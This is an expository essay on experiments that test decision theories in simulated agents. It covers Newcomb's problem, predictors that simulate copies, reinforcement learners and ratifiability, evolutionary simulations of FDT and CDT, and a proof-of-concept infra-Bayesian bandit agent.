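In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's stated accuracy may affect how many participants take one box, so the predictor has to announce a figure, watch what people choose, and adjust the figure until it is true. With people, this would require lying to the early participants, but a programmer can run the same loop on simulated agents and discard the early runs. The population must be mixed, because if every agent follows the same theory and makes the same choice, prediction is trivial and sorting agents into categories adds no information.

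Agents may also have reason to doubt that the predictor's overall accuracy applies to them. Neal considers a predictor that is 70% accurate overall, in a population split into groups of 80% and 20%. He calculates that participants who know which group they are in, but not how either group tends to choose, should be 71.7% confident in the prediction if they are in the larger group and 63.1% confident if they are in the smaller one. With the usual prizes, EDT recommends one box to both groups. But if the small prize is $300,000, EDT recommends one box only when this confidence is above 65%, so EDT agents in the larger group will take one box and those in the smaller group will take both, even though their payoffs are the same. A programmer can avoid this difference by not telling agents which group they belong to.

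### When the predictor runs a copy

Neal thinks that near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99%, would require simulating the participant's thoughts. Simulating a person's thoughts is far beyond present technology, but a program is easy to copy. Neal points out that a predictor could run the copy in the same artificial surroundings on a faster computer and get a perfect forecast.

This convenient method can change what CDT recommends. If the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the copy, it may think that its choice could determine the contents of the box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the calculation for an agent that considers the two equally likely. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if it is the copy and loses $1,000 if it is the original:

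0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends taking one box, and Neal reaches the same figure. Extending the calculation shows that CDT recommends one box whenever the agent's probability of being the copy is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor with only 75% accuracy. It tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and runs a copy of the agent on tails. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should then assign a probability of 1/4 or 1/3 to being the copy, but both are far above 0.1%.

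The argument depends on the copy wanting the original to get the money. Neal finds it bizarre that a copy wouldn't want this, since the two have nearly identical thoughts, but a programmer can specify either. If a copy cares only about its own reward, it has nothing to gain from its choice, so the agent should decide as if it were the original, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. CDT also recommends both boxes if the programmer gives the agent a world model in which it is certainly the original. Experimenters should therefore report whether the agent believes it could be a copy and what it wants if it is one. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a one-boxing agent has departed from CDT.

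### Extended environments

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda et al., 2021) presents a library of environments that run copies of the agent. These extended environments take the agent as an input and can base rewards on what it would do in situations that haven't happened. Newcomblike decision processes are roughly the special case in which those situations differ from the real one only in the latest observation. Extended environments can use any history, including one in which the agent did something it never would.

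In one of these environments, Tempting Button, the agent sees a button on a quarter of its turns. Pushing it earns 1 and not pushing it costs 1. On the other turns, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment asks a copy of the agent what it would do if there were a button, and the agent loses 1 if the copy would push it and gains 1 if not. An agent that always pushes averages

0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5

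while one that never pushes averages +0.5. Pushing a real button has no bad effects, so a CDT agent that is sure it is the original pushes. An FDT agent doesn't, because the same function decides what the copy would do. A CDT agent that might be the copy also holds back, since three-quarters of all button sightings happen in simulation.

Unusually, these environments require the programmer to supply a class, which is a template for making agents, instead of one finished agent. The class must have methods to create an untrained copy, turn an observation into an action, and train a copy on an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. The environment can then give its copy a different past from the real agent's. In another example, the agent earns 1 for acting as it would if all its past rewards had been zero, and loses 1 otherwise. The environment trains one copy on the same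 events with every reward set to zero, and compares its action with the agent's.

The environment has to run copies of the agent, because if it were rewound and the real agent run twice, the agent would remember the first run. The copies must also behave as the original would. Alexander and colleagues require that two copies with the same training act identically within a run. An agent can still use random numbers if it reads them from a fixed list that all its copies share, but it fails the requirement if it writes to a shared file, because running a copy could then change what the original does.

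If the copy reads the same shared list of numbers as the agent, it predicts the agent's action, but if it draws its own numbers, it only samples from the agent's policy, as in Bell and colleagues' bandit.

Some extended environments are too slow to run. One rewards the agent for acting as it would if its history had happened in reverse. Each new event goes at the start of the reversed history, so the environment has to train a new copy of the agent from scratch on every turn. This takes about 5 billion training steps over 100,000 turns, compared with 100,000 steps for an environment that can keep updating one copy.

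Extended environments also make it harder to test fairness by comparing two agents that always behave alike. Alexander and colleagues prove that agents can behave identically in every ordinary environment and still earn different rewards in an extended one. For example, suppose one agent always takes action A, and another takes A unless its history shows that it has already taken B. The second agent never actually takes B, but an extended environment can simulate both agents with a history that contains B and reward only the first. The programmer therefore has to compare what the agents would do in every situation the environment might simulate, as well as what they actually do.

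### Evidence from one action or a whole policy

Once a scenario has several steps, the programmer must also choose between the two sequential versions of EDT. Everitt and colleagues define them, and the sequential version of CDT, by the probability the agent uses for its next observation e, given its history h and next action a:

- Action-evidential: P(e | h, a)
- Policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, the rest of the policy)
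- Causal: P(e | h, do(a))

Each agent adds the value of the next observation to the value it expects from later steps and weights the total by this probability. It works backwards from the last step, so it plans only actions it would still choose when the time came. CDT has only one version because intervening on later actions provides no evidence about what comes before them.

Everitt and colleagues separate the two versions of EDT with a longer form of their parasite story. The agent has a 50% chance of carrying the parasite and can see a doctor, who will cure it. An agent that doesn't go is certain to meet a kitten if healthy but has only a 20% chance if infected. Seeing the doctor has a utility of −4, being sick −10, and petting the kitten 1. Infected agents pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2, so both versions of EDT would refuse to pet.

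For the action-evidential agent, skipping the doctor means a 40% chance of falling sick without meeting a kitten. If it does meet one and refuses to pet it, the chance of infection is only 1 in 21. The value of skipping the doctor is

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

which is worse than paying 4, so the agent goes. The policy-evidential agent also counts its plan not to pet a kitten as evidence of health. This lowers the chance of falling sick without meeting a kitten to 10/31, and skipping the doctor is worth about −3.5. It stays at home.

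This difference depends on a choice that has no effect on the outcome. In the formal version of the problem, an agent that meets no kitten still has to choose between two options, each with a probability of 1/2. Conditioning on the whole policy means conditioning on this choice too, which makes histories without a kitten look less likely. If the option in the agent's policy had a probability close to 1, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would also go to the doctor. The two versions agree once the probability is above about 0.62. A programmer who adds dummy actions to make all runs the same length could therefore change what a policy-evidential agent does.

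Everitt and colleagues programmed all three agents and ran them on this story and two longer versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. In the other, before the forecast, it can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that charges it $2,000 if it takes both boxes.

| Scenario | Action-evidential EDT | Policy-evidential EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite with a doctor | See the doctor | Don't see the doctor | See the doctor |
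| Newcomb's problem with looking | Don't look, take one box | Don't look, take one box | Indifferent to looking, take both |
| Newcomb's problem with a contract | Don't sign, take one box | Don't sign, take one box | Sign, take one box |

In the contract version, every agent ends up taking one box, so an experimenter has to record whether each agent signed the contract to tell the theories apart. With a 99% accurate predictor, signing and taking one box is worth $700,000. The CDT agent gives the box an even chance of being full, so it values refusing and taking both boxes at only $501,000, and it signs. The EDT agents expect $990,000 from refusing and taking one box, so they refuse.

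*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of learning agents that use a single model to predict both what they will observe and what they will do. The researchers chose action-evidential EDT over CDT because it lets similar agents cooperate where CDT agents would not, and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support causal interventions. They left out policy-evidential EDT and FDT as hard to formalise in their setting and less closely related to those models.

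These reasons are practical and don't show that the action-evidential version gives better advice. An experiment on these agents would test that version of EDT, and its results may not hold for the policy-evidential one. Like any EDT agent, these agents must give every available action a probability above zero. Meulemans and colleagues note that they can meet this requirement with a single hypothesis under which everything, including the agent's own behaviour, is uniformly random.

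## Experiments with agents that learn by trial and error

An agent can learn to play Newcomb's problem without following any decision theory. It tries both options, keeps track of the rewards and comes to prefer the one that has brought more reward. The theory that the trained agent resembles depends largely on how the predictor makes its forecasts and on whether the agent scores single actions or whole policies.

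Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, a standard kind of reinforcement learner that estimates the reward it can expect from each action in each state. These estimates are called Q-values. In a bandit problem, a Q-value can be the average reward from an arm so far. A separate rule turns the Q-values into a policy. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries another one. A softmax agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β is the "temperature". At a high temperature it chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Programmers usually lower ε or β over time, so that the agent explores early and later uses what it has learned.

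### Why a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy

Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, provided that two conditions hold. First, the learner must become greedy, meaning that the probability that it takes an action with a lower Q-value than the best falls to zero. Second, its Q-values must become accurate, meaning that if the policy converges, they approach the true values of the actions under that policy. Common learning rules meet the second condition if the learner keeps trying every action, its learning rates are suitable, and rewards vary continuously with the policy.

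The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the learner settles on a policy that sometimes takes action A, although action B would have a higher expected reward under that same policy. The learner's Q-values approach the true values, so B's Q-value eventually stays above A's. A greedy learner's probability of taking A then falls to zero, which contradicts the assumption that the policy it settles on sometimes takes A.

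In the version of Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 5, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing under any policy, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes. Suppose a learner starts out taking one box 99% of the time. One-boxing then pays 9.9 on average and two-boxing 14.9, so the learner shifts toward two-boxing. As it does, the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner's average reward falls from 9.95 to 5 even though two-boxing pays more at every stage. The learner ends up always two-boxing, as a CDT agent would, because both compare actions while holding the policy, and therefore the prediction, fixed.

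The loss is much larger in another of Bell and colleagues' examples. The first of two actions always gives a reward 1 higher than the second, but both rewards are reduced by 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability that the agent takes the first action. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and has an expected reward of about 0.5, while the only ratifiable policy always takes it and gets −24.

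A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, which is that all the actions it still uses yield equal rewards. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing. For example, a learner might get 5 from two-boxing early on, then get 10 from one-boxing and never two-box again. It would look like an EDT or FDT agent, but only because it never tried two-boxing after the reward for it rose to 15.

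A problem can also have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent and an opponent with the same policy each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A a third of the time are all ratifiable, though the last earns only 2/3 on average. The theorem doesn't determine which of these a learner will reach, or whether it will settle at all.

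### Death in Damascus with unequal cities

In Death in Damascus, choosing each city with probability 1/2 is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one. An ε-greedy agent that keeps exploring can't converge to this policy because it always strongly favours one city, but a softmax agent can if the gap between its Q-values shrinks along with the temperature.

This makes the scenario a poor test of learning, though. A softmax agent with a high temperature chooses each city about half the time before it has learned anything, so an observer can't tell success from ignorance. Bell and colleagues therefore simulated Asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which an agent that meets Death in Aleppo gets 5 instead of 0. Let a be the probability of going to Aleppo. Death draws a city from the same policy, so the average rewards are

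Damascus: a × 10 + (1 − a) × 0 = 10a

Aleppo: a × 5 + (1 − a) × 10 = 10 − 5a

A policy that uses both cities is ratifiable only if these are equal, which gives a = 2/3. Always staying and always fleeing both fail, since the other city would pay more. The value of the whole policy is

a(10 − 5a) + (1 − a)(10a) = 20a − 15a²

which is also highest at a = 2/3, where the agent earns 6.67. An untrained agent that tosses a fair coin earns 6.25, so total reward barely separates the two. The frequency of going to Aleppo does so much better.

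Bell and colleagues set the temperature at step n to n^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling. They ran 20,000 simulations for each α that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. The softmax agent reliably reached the ratifiable policy if it cooled slowly enough. Cooling speed matters because it controls how long the agent keeps trying the city that looks worse. If the Q-values differ by 1 after 100 steps, an agent with α = 0.3 still tries that city about once in 55 steps, compared with about once in 22,000 for an agent with α = 0.5.

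Bell and colleagues reliably found a kink in the success rate at α = 0.5 and don't consider it an artefact. Sampling noise may explain it. The error in an average of n rewards shrinks roughly as n^(−0.5), and the softmax rule divides differences between Q-values by the temperature. If the temperature falls faster than the error, chance differences have a growing effect on the agent's choices.

The measure of success was indirect. A run counted as converged if the Q-value for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps. The true value is 6.67 under the ratifiable policy and 5 for an agent that always flees, so the threshold rules out agents stuck in Aleppo. But an agent that fled 90% of the time would also have a true value of 5.5, so an experimenter who wants to know whether agents learned the right mixture should measure their action probabilities directly.

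### Learners that never settle

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, some value-based learners find the best policy, playing each move a third of the time. Bell and colleagues also tried a loss-averse version, in which the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss.

Bell and colleagues plotted five runs of a softmax agent with a temperature of 1/log t at step t, and five of an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01, and none of them settled. The ε-greedy agents kept switching between moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. If an agent mostly plays rock, so does its opponent, and paper starts to look best. Once the agent mostly plays paper, scissors starts to look best. They conjecture that these agents never converge, but haven't proved it. They have a proof for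 an artificial three-armed bandit called the Repellor Problem. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose the arms equally often, but a softmax agent that gets close to this policy learns to move away from it.

Failing to converge sounds like a defect, but here it helps the agent. Let r, p and s be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors. Every round that isn't a draw is equally likely to be a win or a loss, so the policy's average reward is

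−9(rp + ps + rs)

The only ratifiable policy plays each move a third of the time and earns −3, the worst possible result. An agent that always plays rock draws every round and earns 0. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 cycles through the moves, but it plays its current favourite 99% of the time, so it loses only about 0.09 per round. A benchmark that scored learners by whether they converged would therefore give the highest score to learners that settled on the worst policy.

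### Whether learners take one box when the problem repeats

A simple argument suggests that reinforcement learners should take one box in Newcomb's problem. If an agent faces the problem many times, one-boxing is usually followed by the large prize and two-boxing by the small one, so the agent learns to take one box. It may even come to believe that taking one box makes the money appear. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, argues more generally that an agent that repeats whatever was followed by high rewards in similar problems ends up following EDT. This is because the average reward that has followed an action approaches the expected reward conditional on that action, which is the quantity an agent following EDT maximises.

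This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' theorem because the argument assumes a different predictor. If the forecast matches the agent's actual action 99% of the time, one-boxing pays more whatever the agent's policy, so it is the only ratifiable policy and a value-based learner converges to it. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor instead makes its forecast by a separate random draw from the agent's policy.

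When an agent that one-boxes 99% of the time explores by two-boxing, a predictor that forecasts its action has usually left the box empty, while a predictor that samples from its policy has usually filled it. The agent's comparison between the two actions depends on these rare trials. The difference would be hard to see in the predictors' overall accuracy, because the predictor that samples from the policy is still right 98% of the time.

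A programmer can also build a predictor in between. Suppose it matches the agent's action with probability c and otherwise draws from the policy, which one-boxes with probability q. The average rewards are

One box: 10[c + (1 − c)q]

Both boxes: 5 + 10(1 − c)q

One-boxing pays 10c − 5 more than two-boxing, so the learner takes one box if c is above 0.5. With the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, c only has to be above 0.001, so a slight link between the forecast and the individual action is enough to turn a two-boxing learner into a one-boxing one. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the result depends on how much the agent values later rounds, as it does with the predictor that forecasts a repeat of the agent's last choice.

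### Scoring whole policies instead of actions

A learner can also take one box when the predictor samples its prediction from the learner's policy, if the learner assigns values to policies instead of actions. It might commit to one-boxing for 100 rounds, then to two-boxing for 100 rounds, and compare the average payoffs of 10 and 5. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems, in which they include Oesterheld's result, usually assumed that learners assign values to policies. Aryal and colleagues take the theorem about ratifiable policies as a reason to build agents that evaluate policies more directly.

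XOR blackmail can show whether a trial-and-error learner resembles EDT or FDT, which Newcomb's problem can't. If the blackmailer forecasts the actual action perfectly, a learner that scores its actions after receiving a letter will pay, because paying is always followed by a loss of $1,000 and refusing by a loss of $1,000,000. If the blackmailer instead draws its forecast from the learner's policy, the chance of termites given a letter doesn't depend on the action, so paying costs an extra $1,000 and the same learner refuses. A learner that scores whole policies also counts the rounds without a letter. It finds that paying never reduces infestations, so it refuses with either blackmailer.

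| What the learner scores | How the predictor forecasts | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail | Same choices as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Matches the action | One box | Pay | EDT |
| Actions | Draws from the policy | Both boxes | Refuse | CDT |
| Whole policies | Either way | One box | Refuse | FDT |

A value-based learner can produce either the CDT or the EDT pattern without any change to its code, so it would be a mistake to attribute either theory to the learning rule.

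Scoring whole policies can be slow. If 1% of houses have termites, refusing saves an average of $990 per round. But termite losses vary so much that a learner would need about 81,000 rounds with each policy before this difference was twice its standard error. A programmer can avoid most of this variation by testing both policies on the same sequence of houses.

Researchers now study the same difficulty under the name performative reinforcement learning, with applications such as recommendation systems that change what their users want. A policy is performatively stable, the counterpart of ratifiable, if it is optimal in the environment it brings about. It is performatively optimal if it earns the most once the environment has responded to it. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier algorithms in this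 field were designed only to find stable policies, which can fall short of the performatively optimal one by a constant amount. Those algorithms retrain the agent repeatedly, each time treating the environment as fixed, which in the Newcomb bandit leads straight to two-boxing.

Chen and Huang's algorithm instead tries slightly different policies and estimates how the total reward changes. In the Newcomb bandit, a policy that one-boxes 50% of the time earns 7.5 and one that one-boxes 60% of the time earns 8, so the algorithm would move toward one-boxing. Chen and Huang prove that it reaches the optimum efficiently, but only if the environment responds smoothly to the policy, the agent visits every state often enough, and a bonus for randomness outweighs the environment's response. The bonus also changes which policy is optimal. In the Newcomb bandit, the best policy one-boxes 99.3% of the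 time if the bonus has a weight of 1, but only 73% of the time if the weight is 5.

Other researchers still aim for stability. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, measures an agent's distance from stability as the amount it could gain by switching policies while the environment kept responding to its current one. This gap is 0 for an agent that always takes both boxes and 5 for one that always takes only one, even though the one-boxer earns twice as much. Mandal proves that a learner can drive a local version of the gap to zero even if the environment responds abruptly to small changes in policy. The Newcomb bandit has only one state, which makes the local and global versions the same, so a learner with this guarantee gives up one-boxing there.

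### Decision theories in an evolving population

A population can adapt by trial and error even if no individual in it learns. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) gave simulated agents fixed decision rules and let the more successful ones spread. After each generation, the program copied 1% of the agents, removed 1%, and reassigned 0.1% to a random type. High earners were more likely to be copied, and low earners were more likely to be removed. The simulation compared FDT with CDT and included a few simpler agents. Topper describes EDT but left it out because of its "problems and unpopularity".

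The first game was a prisoner's dilemma between randomly paired agents. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and the other player got 1. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. The defectors stood in for CDT. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated only if the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, their expected payoff was 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. The FDT agents eventually took over the population.

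FDT also did well with six sets of random payoffs, but it needed a reliable enough signal. At an accuracy of 0.6 or below, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents, but at about 0.65 they eventually won. When CDT agents began with a large majority, FDT agents took over only if there were mutations; otherwise, CDT agents continued to outnumber them by about nine to one. Mutation pushes the types toward equal numbers regardless of their payoffs, so it may have added FDT agents until they met one another often enough to cooperate.

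The result shows that agents do well if they can recognise and cooperate with their own kind, but not that they need FDT to do so. An agent with the simple rule "cooperate if the signal shows my own type" would have earned as much, and so would an EDT agent that treated its choice as evidence of what a similar opponent would do. Topper also concedes a flaw in the FDT agents. Their program tied their choices to the signal and not to what they believed, so even when the whole population used FDT, they defected if the signal wrongly indicated another type, and averaged 6.7 per game instead of 7.

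The second game was the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, with prizes of 1,000 and 10,000 and a 99% accurate predictor. Topper started with 3,000 agents, half CDT and half FDT, and FDT quickly took over. It did so even when every agent initially used CDT. Topper wanted to settle the dispute over this problem empirically, but the simulation adds little to what can be calculated from its assumptions. The programmer stipulated that FDT agents take one box when both are full and that the predictor can detect this, which gives them an average of 9,910 per round, compared with 1,100 for CDT agents. Causal theorists already accept these figures, and selection would favour CDT if each round began with two full boxes.

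Topper then drew the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random. FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs. An FDT agent one-boxes in this game only if the small prize divided by the large one is below (2a − 1)/a, where a is the accuracy. If the accuracy is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, and the prizes are two uniform random numbers with the larger used as the large prize, this holds in about 61% of cases. In the others, FDT and CDT agents behave identically, so the run can't favour either theory.

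In the third game, players guessed a number from 0 to 100 and tried to get close to two-thirds of the average guess. The population began with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and agents that guessed at random. FDT agents took everyone's guesses into account, including those of other FDT agents, and guessed 21.05, which was exactly right. CDT agents ignored the other CDT agents and guessed 23.68. The score was 1 divided by the error, up to a maximum of 1,000, so the FDT agents scored 1,000 and the CDT agents about 0.38. Once the random guessers had nearly died out, both remaining types guessed close to zero, FDT lost its advantage, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT.

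A CDT agent believes that its guess has no effect on the others, but it can still predict them, so this handicap isn't part of CDT. If the CDT agents had correctly predicted one another, both types would have guessed 20, again exactly right. Topper acknowledges that the CDT agents' reasoning was shallow. The comparison therefore measures a difference in beliefs that the programmer built in, as well as any difference between the theories.

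### What a trained agent's choices reveal

The reward can depend on a decision theory. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, which serves as the reward function would in reinforcement learning. The overseer can use either EDT's or CDT's formula to estimate how much good the agent's action did.

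In one version of Newcomb's problem, the overseer who scores the agent sees how much money it received. The overseer's formula then makes no difference, and the agent's own theory determines its choice. In another version, the overseer sees only the agent's choice. With the usual prizes and a 90% accurate predictor, an overseer who uses EDT's formula scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. The agent's choice causes its score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. If the overseer uses CDT's formula, two-boxing always scores 1,000 more, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes.

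A programmer can create the second situation by accident. Because rewards in a simulation are noisy, the programmer may give the agent the average reward for its action instead of a random draw. This average can be calculated either by conditioning on the action or by holding the contents of the box fixed, and the choice can determine what the agent learns.

Oesterheld leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes current reinforcement learning algorithms. For the simple learners in Bell and colleagues' experiments, a single choice is weak evidence of which theory fits. A learner may take both boxes with only two Q-values and no causal graph. One-boxing may result from a predictor that matches the learner's action, a preference for whole policies, an overseer who favours one-boxing, or too little exploration. Changing one of these factors at a time would show which matter.

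An agent built on CDT, EDT or FDT can work out what to do in XOR blackmail the first time it receives a letter, if it has the probabilities and graphs that its theory requires. A learner with a table of Q-values from Newcomb's problem has no learned values for the letter, so its first response depends on the initial values the programmer chose.

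## Experiments with agents built from a formal theory

A programmer can write a theory's decision rule directly into an agent instead of letting the agent learn by trial and error. The agent then uses its beliefs to calculate the value of each policy before it acts. Such an experiment may only reproduce what the programmer put in, as Topper's simulation of the transparent boxes largely did. We can learn something from a run if the rule's consequences are hard to work out by hand, or if a bug or an approximation could have made the agent depart from its theory.

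The main example is Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent, from May 2026. They describe it as the first proof-of-concept implementation of infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning. It handles only problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes, such as bandits and one-step versions of Newcomb's problem. They ran four tests, only some of which could have come out differently for an agent built on a rival theory.

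### How the agent stores and updates its beliefs

An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution over its hypotheses and values a policy by its average reward across them. The infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions, each with a weight and a constant attached. Aryal and colleagues call such a package an a-measure. Under a single a-measure, a policy is worth

weight × expected reward + constant

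The agent calculates this for every a-measure in the set and takes the lowest result as the policy's value. It does this for each policy on a finite list, which can include randomised policies. It then picks the policy with the highest value and draws an action from it. The program passes both the action and the policy to the environment, so a predictor can read the policy.

Within one a-measure, the agent learns as a Bayesian would. For each arm of a bandit, the program needs only the number of pulls N and the number of rewards R, because the order of the rewards doesn't matter. If the arm's reward probability might be any of several values pᵢ, with prior probabilities cᵢ, a particular record of pulls has the probability

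Σ cᵢ · pᵢ^R · (1 − pᵢ)^(N − R)

Suppose the reward probability is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, and the arm pays on three of four pulls. The likelihood of those results is 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.019 if the probability is 0.3 and 0.7³ × 0.3 = 0.103 if it is 0.7. The agent therefore becomes 84% confident that the probability is 0.7 and expects the next pull to pay with probability 0.64.

Updating is harder when there are several a-measures. Suppose the agent observes something that had a probability of 50% under a-measure A and only 1% under a-measure B. The agent multiplies A's weight by 0.5 and B's by 0.01. Small weights produce small values, so an agent that looks for the lowest value would then be guided mostly by B, the worse predictor. To prevent this, the agent increases each a-measure's constant by the reward it would have expected from the observations that did not occur.

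For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the agent would have received 1 if it had observed anything else. It now chooses between option X, which gives a reward of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, and option Y, which gives 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B.

| Option and method | Value under A | Value under B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, weights only | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Y, weights only | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
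| X, weights and constants | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 0.002 + 0.99 = 0.992 | 0.9 |
| Y, weights and constants | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.008 + 0.99 = 0.998 | 0.6 |

With weights alone the agent picks Y, which is better only if B is right. Adding the constants makes it pick X. The last two rows also show the values the agent would have given, before the observation, to the plans "choose X if this happens" and "choose Y if this happens". The agent therefore carries out the plan it would have made in advance, which is called dynamic consistency. A final step rescales all the values together, which doesn't change their order.

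A set such as "every reward probability between 0.3 and 0.7" contains infinitely many distributions, but a worst case always lies at an extreme point, here 0.3 or 0.7. The program therefore stores and updates only the extreme points. This keeps the calculation exact in small problems, but Aryal and colleagues have not extended it to large sets of hypotheses or continuous states.

### A match with an ordinary Bayesian agent

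An infra-Bayesian agent with only one a-measure in its set should behave exactly like a Bayesian agent, because there are no other a-measures to consider when finding the worst case. Aryal and colleagues checked this on four two-armed bandits in which the second arm was better by different margins. Both agents used the same grid of possible reward probabilities, a uniform prior over the grid and the same random seeds. Their curves for cumulative regret and for the probability of choosing the second arm were identical.

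This is a control scenario, and a disagreement would have exposed a bug in how the program counts rewards or updates probabilities. But the set contains only one a-measure, so the test can't detect some other bugs. A program that mistakenly took the highest value in the set instead of the lowest would also pass, because the two are the same. So would a program that calculated the constant wrongly, because here the constant raises every policy's value by the same amount. Catching these errors requires at least two a-measures and an answer worked out by hand, as in the example with X and Y.

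### The interval bandit

In the second test, the set has more than one member. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities within these ranges at every step, possibly to the agent's disadvantage, so past rewards are no guide to future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2, even if arm 1 has given rewards more often so far. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because the mechanism could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward once the agent switched.

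The agent's regret is at most 0.3 per step, which happens if arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can have a regret of up to 0.5 per step, which happens if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. Over 100 steps, the worst-case regrets are 30 and 50, respectively.

Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were certain of one corner of the allowed region. There are four corners, and a Bayesian agent pulls arm 1 at only one of them:

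| Believed probabilities (arm 1, arm 2) | Bayesian agent's choice |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4 | Arm 2 |
| 0.3, 0.8 | Arm 2 |
| 0.7, 0.4 | Arm 1 |
| 0.7, 0.8 | Arm 2 |

The worst classical result therefore comes from an agent that is sure of the one corner where arm 1 is better. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the whole region would pull arm 2, as the infra-Bayesian agent does. Their point is only that a Bayesian agent needs a prior, which the intervals don't supply. That is true, but the choice of arm is still poor evidence for the infra-Bayesian rule, because nearly any sensible rule for choosing under uncertainty would select arm 2. Its interval is arm 1's moved up by 0.1, so it has the better worst case, average and best case, and the smaller maximum regret.

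### Intervals that separate the rules

Different intervals make a better test. As an original illustration, which Aryal and colleagues did not run, suppose arm 1 of a bandit pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Arm 1 is better on average but has the lower worst case.

| Rule | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case reward | 0.3 | 0.4 | Arm 2 |
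| Highest average under a uniform prior | 0.6 | 0.5 | Arm 1 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | Arm 1 |

The third rule, minimax regret, is another common way to choose without probabilities. It picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best alternative, whereas the infra-Bayesian rule picks the option with the best worst case in absolute terms. If an agent pulls arm 2, the experimenter can rule out minimax regret and a uniform prior.

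If the agent pulls arm 1, it could be minimising maximum regret or following the Bayesian rule with a uniform prior, but letting it randomise can separate the two. Suppose the mechanism sets the probabilities before the agent draws its action, and the agent pulls arm 1 with probability x. Its maximum regret is the larger of 0.5(1 − x), its regret if arm 1 is much better, and 0.3x, its regret if arm 2 is. These are equal when x is 0.625, which lowers the maximum regret to about 0.19. An agent that minimises maximum regret and can randomise therefore pulls arm 1 on 62.5% of trials. The Bayesian agent with a uniform prior always pulls it, and the infra-Bayesian agent never does.

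Pulling arm 2 still doesn't prove that an agent is infra-Bayesian. A Bayesian agent that expects arm 1 to pay with probability 0.45 and arm 2 with probability 0.5 would do the same. Any single choice between the arms fits some prior, so the experimenter needs a second scenario to rule out every prior. The experimenter can keep the same arms and give the agent the same information about them, but pay it when an arm fails. Arm 1 then pays with a probability between 0.1 and 0.7, and arm 2 still pays with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lowest probabilities, 0.1 and 0.4, and takes arm 2 again. But a Bayesian agent that strictly prefers arm 2 in the first scenario thinks arm 2 is more likely to succeed than arm 1, and therefore less likely to fail, so it switches to arm 1 in the second. No single prior leads to a strict preference for arm 2 in both scenarios.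 Daniel Ellsberg used the same pattern in 1961 to argue that people's choices under uncertainty don't always fit a single set of probabilities.

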